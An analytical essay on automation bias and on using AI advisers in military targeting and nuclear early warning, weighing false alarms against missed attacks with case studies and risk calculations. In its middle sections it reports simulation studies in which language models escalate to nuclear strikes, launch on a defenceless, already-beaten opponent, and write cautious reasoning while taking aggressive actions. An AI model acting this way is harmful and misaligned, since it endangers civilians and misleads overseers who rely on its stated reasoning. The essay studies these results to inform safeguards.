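*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes one of the standard experiments. Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, and some also had a computer that alerted them to problems. The computer was usually right. When it failed to report a problem, students with the computer noticed the problem 59% of the time, while students with only the gauges noticed the same problems 97% of the time. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

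Professionals behave much the same way. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning that the other instruments did not support. The pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire, they said such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire, and many remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. The crew of the *Vincennes* had made the same kind of mistake about an airliner's altitude.

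The largest study with a military task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first guess, received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on participants' confidence in their own ability, the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

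People with a middling knowledge of AI trusted it most. This is a concern for a military that is giving chatbots to three million people, because a short course could move staff from ignorance to that level. However, the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for shooting down a friendly aircraft, and trained operators might behave differently.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants had to remember whether a target they had glimpsed was an enemy or a civilian, and then decide whether to fire. To make the stakes vivid, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage drone strikes do. After participants identified each target, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58% of the time in one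 experiment and 67% in the other. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about half the time, no better than chance. The robot's disagreement made people hesitate, but they doubted correct answers as readily as wrong ones.

Most of the evidence on experts comes from doctors, because hospitals adopted decision support early. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten scans and wrong for twelve of the next 40.

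| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to check its answers. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, but did not have to follow it. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

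Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice made them abandon a correct one. A time limit did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. If the same were true in a warning centre, wrong advice would mislead hurried officers no more often, but their errors would be more serious. A study of tissue samples is weak evidence for that, however.

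Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The evidence from radiologists suggests this is slightly too pessimistic, since long experience of reading scans unaided gave the best of them a judgment of their own to compare with the machine's. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of nuclear attacks, and doubts like Petrov's about a new system fade as it proves reliable.

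### When people ignore good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of trusting an algorithm too little, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster, whose larger errors they forgave.

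Experts may be especially prone to discounting an algorithm's advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living discounted the advice, which made them less accurate.

These findings conflict less with those on automation bias than they seem to. In the forecasting studies, people had seen the model's errors or were professionals confident in their own judgement. In the automation bias studies, the students and pilots were busy, the system had usually been right, and its latest mistake was hidden among other instruments. Distrust seems to follow a visible error, so it would help only after an incident like the one with the Chinese ship.

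Distrusting everything would be no safeguard either, since an officer who dismissed a correct AI warning out of professional pride could leave a real attack unanswered. A good operator needs to doubt the system more when it is wrong than when it is right, and people are not very good at that. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Teams outperformed both the human and the AI when the human was the better performer alone, but they did worse than the AI when the AI was better, apparently because people overruled it at the wrong moments.

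### Patriot, 2003

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, based on the aircraft's flight path, and the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The British inquiry blamed several things. The computer's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad for Iraq, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications, so it could not easily check with anyone else. The inquiry also examined the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but gave little attention to recognising false alarms. It found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably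 have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed, so hesitation would probably have saved lives.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported poor identification equipment, poor coordination between units, and overly automatic operation. Patriot had been set up to defend against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were few missiles and some 41,000 allied flights, so nearly everything it detected was friendly.

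People disagree about how much of this was automation bias. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, emphasised training that led operators to trust the machine uncritically. Others point to the identification failures, which would have misled a sceptical operator too. The battery's operators could not see the Tornado's identification fault, and a minute gave them very little time to find a second source.

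### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) and others that demanded the full investigation.

Investigators traced the error largely to old data. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, and the building had once belonged to an Iranian naval site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Officers reviewed the building several times after that, but no one updated the entry.

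AI's role is disputed. The military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir command platform that included Anthropic's Claude model, and the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Common Dreams reported that members of Congress asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. The senators who wrote about the Chinese ship cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on the outdated data. None of this establishes that AI chose the school, since planners working without AI could have made the same mistake from a wrong database entry.

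It is also unclear how much anyone checked. American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which analysts examine the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is not known whether it vetted them in this way. Shanahan, who once led the project that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

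One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. In practice many people share the work and prepare some of it in advance, but the figure illustrates how speed limits the time for review. Keating cites a similar report about Gaza from *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, which said soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed this, saying its analysts examined each target independently.

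The officials whose second look saved the Chinese ship could compare the report with its sources. At Minab, an officer who reread the entry would have seen the site listed as a naval facility, as it was on the strike list. To catch the error, he would have needed a newer photograph, a public map or the analyst's note.

### Could AI give people more time to doubt?

AI can give people a reason to hesitate that they would otherwise lack. An AI adviser might have found that note. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. In 1995, a program that matched radar tracks with launch notices could within seconds have shown Russia's radar crews the Norwegian notice they had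 never received.

Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and make detection more consistent. It might also sort evidence faster. Officers took about six minutes to be sure that the alarm of November 1979 was false. If software could do the same check in one minute, a president facing a similar alarm today could have five more minutes, a large part of the roughly thirteen minutes available after radar confirms an intercontinental attack.

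An AI filter that removes most false alarms could make officers more likely to trust the false ones that remain. Suppose that one in 1,000 initial signs of attack were real, and that the filter removed 99% of the false ones and kept 99% of the real ones. Of 1,000 signs, about ten false ones would get through, almost always along with the real one, so any alarm that reached the officers would still be false about ten times in eleven. But they would see about 11 alarms instead of 1,000, each passed by a system that had been right about nearly every sign, and they would have had far less practice at dismissing them. The real proportion of attacks is surely much lower than one in 1,000, so an even larger share of the remaining alarms would be false. The filter would also discard the warning of one real attack in 100.

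Whether people get the minutes that AI saves depends on their commanders. If a warning crew finishes its assessment two minutes early, it can use them for a second check, or its superiors can come to expect the answer two minutes sooner. Strategic Command says it aims to accelerate decisions, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy applies AI from campaign planning to what it calls "kill chain execution". Shanahan thinks that if AI greatly shortens nuclear decisions or reduces people's part in them, the risks will probably outweigh the benefits. Shen Yi, a cyberspace specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a similar point about the Chinese ship. He told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the danger comes when speed takes precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

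## Would an AI hesitate?

If officers often accept what an AI adviser tells them, some of the caution would have to come from the AI. A model can show all three forms of hesitation by putting off a recommendation, asking for confirmation or declining to recommend an irreversible act. Researchers can measure how often it does so without settling whether anything inside it resembles doubt. Most of the evidence comes from simulated crises run with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

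### Twenty-one simulated crises

The early results came from models that companies have since replaced. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations, using models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another experiment from those years compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

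*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, is the study that drew the most headlines. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

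In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the step for a limited nuclear strike or went further. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but this is the share of games in which it happened, not the share of decisions. The figure may also overstate how often weapons were used, because two of the steps above a limited strike are threats against cities, and a game in which a model only made such a threat would apparently still count toward the 95%.

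| Share of each model's games | Limited nuclear strike or beyond | Threat of all-out attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly.

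GPT-5.2 appeared to behave very differently under a deadline. It reached the nuclear-strike step in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, including one in which the enemy was about to launch, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The rules also penalized waiting, so a model that relied on its instructions had little reason to hold back. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the prompt for both players included the line "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation".

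Expressions of doubt did not reliably lead to caution. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened the enemy's cities. An officer who read only the reasoning might have thought Claude was being careful.

### 380,000 answers to single questions

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI released in August 2026, gives a calmer picture. It presented 151 scenarios to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a named nuclear state on how far to escalate. It could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question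 five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

The state the model was advising made the biggest difference. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different doctrines. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. Nuclear choices rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2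 and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The benchmark's models nearly always avoided nuclear use, so *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) goes too far when it says simulation research has proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons. But a crisis involves many decisions, and a model that rarely chooses nuclear use on a single question could still be dangerous over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹).

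### What these games leave out

Losing a simulated war has no consequences for a model, and the model may treat the crisis as a game because it is one. People also treat simulated crises as games. About two-thirds of the participants in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation launched, by Weiner's count. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran their exercises with human players, so their results can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

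Games with AI players don't always escalate to war. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. This surprised the researchers, so they raised the stakes.

The biggest gap is that neither large study gave a model a false alarm that it could have exposed by asking a question. Payne's models received intelligence reports but had no way to check them, and the benchmark did not offer a request for more information as an answer. With "none of the above" added to a small sample of the benchmark's questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine the existing options or attach conditions to them. These studies therefore measure how readily a model recommends escalation, not whether it would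 compare a warning with the sensors, as the officers in Omaha did in June 1980.

### Knowing when the evidence is too weak

To ask for a second look, a model has to recognise that it doesn't know enough. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a simple version of this ability. It asks models factual questions, allows them to decline, and counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

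Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, it will give 24 wrong answers, and more than a quarter of its answers will be false. If the second guesses wrongly on only 5% of the rest, it will give two wrong answers, and an officer could reasonably act on its answers with far less checking. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can do much to make a model decline to answer when it doesn't know, though a model that declines too readily would be useless in a warning centre.

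A model can decline to guess a date more easily than it can doubt a radar track. Like the officers, it would have needed separate access to the sensor data to show that the missile counts of June 1980 were false.

A designer could use the instability that Jensen and colleagues found by putting the same question to a model several times and having the system stop and call a person whenever the answers differed. This check would have flagged most of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, since 78% of them came from questions on which other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. But it would miss bad advice that a model gives every time, so it would have helped less with Gemini, which was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

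### Giving weight to what cannot be undone

An adviser who is sure of the facts can still have good reason to hold back, because some acts are irreversible. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an AI would do so. Nine models each advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed state, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The models were told that this was an academic game and that their leaders expected to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

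Touchent varied how well Alpha was doing. In one version, Alpha was losing and could win only by launching. In another, the sides were even. In the third, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win anyway, so it would lose nothing by waiting, and a launch would only remove uncertainty. Each model answered each version 30 times per language.

| Launches, as a share of runs | Losing, English | Level, English | Already winning, English | Already winning, Japanese |
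|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

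Five of the nine models usually destroyed a defenceless country they had already beaten. Claude Opus never did so in either language, which shows that a model can refrain from a pointless strike even when nobody has mentioned the victims.

For some models, the language mattered a lot. Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt for the version in which Alpha was already winning, and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In the original English runs of that version, it launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning included moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. That doesn't prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together. But a commander couldn't rely on a safeguard that weakens when the working language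 changes.

A weakness of the test is that a launch in a board game kills nobody. The test measures how readily a model considers human consequences that the prompt leaves out, whereas everyone in a real warning centre would know what was at stake.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in every one of Touchent's English runs, reached the nuclear-strike step in nine of its fourteen games in Payne's study, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers on the benchmark. The rules, options and wording account for most of the difference, so there is no single rate at which GPT-5.2 chooses nuclear weapons.

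A prompt's wording can also increase restraint. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland, played by eight newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. A designer could therefore write caution into a model's instructions, but anyone who controlled those instructions in a crisis could remove it.

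### The case for a calmer adviser

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think people overrate human judgment in war. War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the first of their series of three essays from September 2024, draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. These are a fairly predictable environment, plenty of practice, and quick, clear feedback. Firefighters often have all three, but war rarely provides them. The essay also cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical formulas predicted at least as accurately as clinicians. People who review the same complex information twice often reach different conclusions.

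People also "tire, make mistakes, get emotional, and forget", as Hill and Gerras write in the last essay. On B-59, for example, Savitsky was exhausted and overheated, and believed he was under attack, when he reportedly called for the nuclear torpedo. A lack of air or sleep would not have affected software with the same information.

In the second essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that an AI built to be sensitive to human risk "may produce more compassionate choices" than a person using an AI built only to support decisions. They cite an experiment in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected the applicants. If people respond similarly to targets selected by an algorithm, using AI only to support decisions could make the person deciding more callous, even though the aim is to preserve human judgment.

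Hill and Gerras write mainly about fast conventional war, however, and only part of their case carries over to nuclear weapons. They expect people who must approve large numbers of decisions to approve them in bundles, defer to the AI or quietly change its settings. They conclude that human approval will slow the system down too much, but in a nuclear warning centre that delay is much of the reason for having people there. The argument that an AI would be steadier than a tired or frightened officer still applies, and their proposal to settle it by testing AI systems against the best human experts is fair.

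Fear can also be an advantage. Payne suggests that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack the horror that partly sustains the nuclear taboo. Fear seems to have pushed Savitsky towards using the torpedo, but he had only moments to act. Kennedy and Khrushchev had days, and they feared starting a war. An AI without fear might therefore do better than a captain in Savitsky's position, but worse than a leader who fears starting a war and has time to think.

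### Objections to relying on it

Singer points out that there is no training data on fighting a nuclear war, and that data from other wars is a poor guide because no two wars are alike. Hill and Gerras could reply that officers have never seen a nuclear war either. The lack of data also affects the two sides of the always/never tradeoff differently. Warning centres have dealt with thousands of harmless detections and a few serious false alarms, so developers could test how often an AI accepted a false warning. To test how often it would dismiss a real attack, of which they have no record, they would need simulations, and these could contain only the kinds of attack that somebody had imagined.

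Copies of a model also share its mistakes. Three officers who each misjudge one warning in ten will rarely all be wrong at once if they judge independently. Three copies of a model with the same error rate could all be wrong almost one time in ten, because they have the same training and would receive the same data. If one model had assessed the mistaken Soviet alert order of the mid-1970s at every command centre, it might have made the same judgement, right or wrong, at all of them.

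Copies of a model sometimes disagree, as the benchmark's repeated runs show. But much of that variation comes from chance in how a model generates text, not from separate knowledge or experience. A vote among copies would remove some random errors but leave the shared ones. Using models from different companies should help, though perhaps less than it seems. In Touchent's test, models from OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all launched in at least 83% of the English runs in every version.

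Designers could instead set fixed thresholds in advance, which would not vary with the wording of a prompt. This is difficult because false alarms have had such different causes. A rule to ignore any warning of fewer than ten missiles would have excluded Petrov's five in 1983 but not the 2,020 on Omaha's screen in June 1980, and it could also miss a small strike on the leadership. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would not have ruled out the missiles that Soviet forces fired for training in March 1980, since those were real. Probably nobody in 1960 would have written a rule telling the Thule radar's operators to find out where Khrushchev was. A language model could consider such a fact if somebody supplied it, but its answer might then depend on how they phrased it.

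Nazir and Imtiaz describe a "default-to-delay" rule, under which any unusual input would automatically slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. This would build in some of the caution that Petrov showed, and designers would not have to predict what the next false alarm will look like. But nobody has seen a real nuclear attack, so a real one might also look unusual and trigger the delay. An enemy that knew about the rule could also feed the system strange data to gain a few minutes. Those minutes would matter a great deal to a country that depended on missiles in silos, though little to one that could retaliate from submarines.

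## How should the tradeoff decide what is delegated to AI?

Whether a few extra minutes of checking are worth having depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the alarm is real, A the loss from waiting if it is, and N the loss from acting if it is not. Waiting has an expected loss of P × A, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − P) × N. It makes sense to act only if

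P × A > (1 − P) × N

or, rearranged, if P is greater than N/(A + N). A is the stake on the "always" side of the tradeoff and N the stake on the "never" side. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If acting on a false alarm is ten times worse than waiting through a real one, the threshold is 91%. If it is a hundred times worse, the threshold is 99%. The earlier calculation about Perimeter used the same rule, with A set to *q* × N.

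Smaller steps have lower thresholds. Starting bomber engines on a false alarm uses some fuel and frightens the crews. If that harm is a thousandth of the harm of losing the bombers on the ground, starting the engines makes sense at any probability of attack above about 0.1%. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command could therefore reasonably start engines on much less evidence than a president would need for a launch. Timing also affects A. Even a certain warning is worth very little if it arrives too late to use. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) examines when an intelligence analyst should alert a senior official, balancing false alerts against missed ones while allowing for the lead time that the response needs.

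### Why waiting costs less than it seems

A includes only the extra loss from waiting, so it is easy to overestimate it by counting everything an attack would destroy. The people under the first warheads die whether the president launches early or late. In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, even the smallest strike on the president's list would kill more Russians than the reported attack would kill Americans. If the alarm was false, Russia would still have its submarines to retaliate with.

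An early launch can save silo missiles and perhaps destroy some weapons the enemy has held back, but American submarines on patrol survive either way. Notes published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) summarise an analysis that found enough of the command system would survive to carry out massive retaliation, even if the retaliation came late.

The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* gives two reasons for a larger A. An attack might paralyse the command system, and a late strike might be much less effective. Both reasons apply more strongly to Russia, which keeps fewer submarines at sea.

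They could become stronger for the United States too. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, doubts that submarines can stay hidden for even another five to ten years as AI gets better at picking faint signals out of noise. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, doesn't think submarines will lose their ability to hide soon. If A rose from a tenth of N to half of N, the threshold for launching would fall from 91% to 67%.

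The rule takes the chance of an attack as given, so it leaves out deterrence. An enemy who expected the United States to wait might be more willing to attack, but that doesn't make any particular alarm more likely to be real.

### A worked example

American officers met about 98 times a year in 1979 and 1980 to discuss detections that might have threatened North America. As an illustration, if that rate continued for a century and one real attack came in that time, about one alarm in 9,800 would be real.

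The next case adds a machine that passes on every real attack and one in 1,000 false alarms. A person then stops nine in ten of the remaining false alarms but also, by mistake, one in ten real attacks. The last row replaces that person with one who sees only the machine's output and stops nine in ten alarms, whether real or false.

| | False alarms per century | Real attacks per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
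|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9,800 | 1 | about 0.01% |
| After the machine | 9.8 | 1 | about 9% |
| After a selective person | 0.98 | 0.9 | about 48% |
| After an unselective person | 0.98 | 0.1 | about 9% |

Each check multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by a ratio, the share of real attacks it lets through divided by the share of false alarms it lets through. The ratio is 1,000 for the machine and nine (0.9 divided by 0.1) for the selective person. For the unselective person it is one, so the odds don't change, and it would still be one if that person stopped half of all alarms or none.

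Even 48% falls short of the threshold if launching by mistake is worse than waiting by mistake. Reaching 91% would take another independent check with a likelihood ratio of about 11. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the American option to launch under attack depends on "medium or high confidence" in the warning, but it is hard to know what probability that means. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) mention a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

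Nobody knows the true inputs to these calculations. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may be fuzzy because there is so little evidence for estimating them. If a real attack came once in a thousand years, the selective person's 48% would drop to about 8%. The number of alarms also matters. The American count of these meetings ranged from 43 to 255 a year between 1977 and 1983, which would put the chance after the machine's check at 19% for the lowest count and 4% for the highest.

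### What selective doubt costs

The selective person in the example stops nearly nine false alarms a century but leaves one real attack in ten unanswered, or one every thousand years. By the rule, that tradeoff is worthwhile unless A is more than 88 times N. The unselective person stops just as many false alarms but leaves nine real attacks in ten unanswered, nine times as many as the selective person.

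Hesitation that is equally likely for real and false alarms makes launches rarer, which is an improvement if 9% is too low a probability to act on. But a government that wants rarer launches can stop planning to launch on warning, and doesn't need a person to refuse at random. The reason to have a person there is to tell real alarms from false ones.

To tell false alarms from real ones, a person needs information that the machine's output doesn't contain. The officers in Omaha could look at the satellite data directly. Slemon, at NORAD in 1960, had no second sensor, but he asked where Khrushchev was. Automation bias also prevents people from telling alarms apart, because someone who accepts every alarm is as unselective as someone who rejects every alarm.

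Delay can also help separate false alarms from real attacks without any special insight, because new data tend to disprove false alarms but not real attacks. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models accidental war and assumes that the time needed to expose a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is 3.5 minutes, about 40% of false alarms are still unexplained after 3.25 minutes, but only 1.4% after 15 minutes.

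### How likely is a launch on a false alarm?

Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree, a diagram of which failures have to coincide before a disaster happens. In the main branch, a false alarm has to reach the threat assessment level, officers have to pass it up to the leaders, and the leaders have to decide to launch. They assumed that false alarms occur at random, at an average rate taken from American records. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges because no single value was reliable.

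The median result was a 0.9% chance each year that the United States or Russia would launch on a false alarm. The mean was 2%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would believe such a warning only during a crisis lowered the median to 0.3%.

Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of professional forecasters assessed the war risk in 2022 and thought a false alarm or an accident was the most likely cause of nuclear escalation.

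| | What they estimated | Forecast | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible at any time | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | yearly estimate | median 0.9%, mean 2% |
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible only in a crisis | the same | yearly estimate | median 0.3%, mean 1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | a country wrongly believes it is under attack and launches, by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
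| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | the same | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Metaculus | full-scale nuclear war from any cause, starting in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |

The highest median is about 45 times the lowest, although the highest covers only two countries. A gap that large makes a big difference over a lifetime. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* calculates that a 1% yearly risk of any kind of nuclear use makes such use more likely than not by 2100, while a 0.04% yearly risk means a 1 in 33 chance.

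Much of the uncertainty is about whether people would hesitate. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues had only one case from which to estimate whether leaders would launch on a serious false warning in calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. If every probability is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, that case gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch the next time. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely. Podvig doubts that the 1995 warning reached Yeltsin in the way Yeltsin described, and if he is right, even that one case would not count. Anyone who shares Tertrais's view that officials are generally prudent would choose a figure much lower than one in three and get a much lower estimate of the risk.

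The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating total risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could be confident the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because people would have more time to identify false alarms. The survey's experts favoured other measures. Their median estimate was that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter.

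### Approval in series and in parallel

When several people must all agree before anything happens, they act in series, and each one adds a chance to stop a mistake. When any one of them can act alone, they act in parallel, and each one adds a chance that the job gets done. Suppose that crews err independently, and that each would launch in 1% of the cases where it shouldn't and 95% of the cases where it should.

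| Arrangement | Launches when it shouldn't | Launches when it should |
|---|---|---|
| One crew | 1% | 95% |
| Two crews, both must agree | 0.01% | 90% |
| Two crews, either can act | 2% | 99.75% |
| Five crews, any two can act | 0.1% | 99.997% |

Requiring a second crew to approve a launch makes wrongful launches a hundred times rarer, but the system then fails to carry out one proper order in ten. Letting either crew launch alone makes that failure rarer but wrongful launches more common. Requiring any two of five crews, as an American missile squadron does, makes both errors rarer than they are with a single crew. This is one of the few ways to improve "always" and "never" together, and it depends entirely on the crews' errors being independent.

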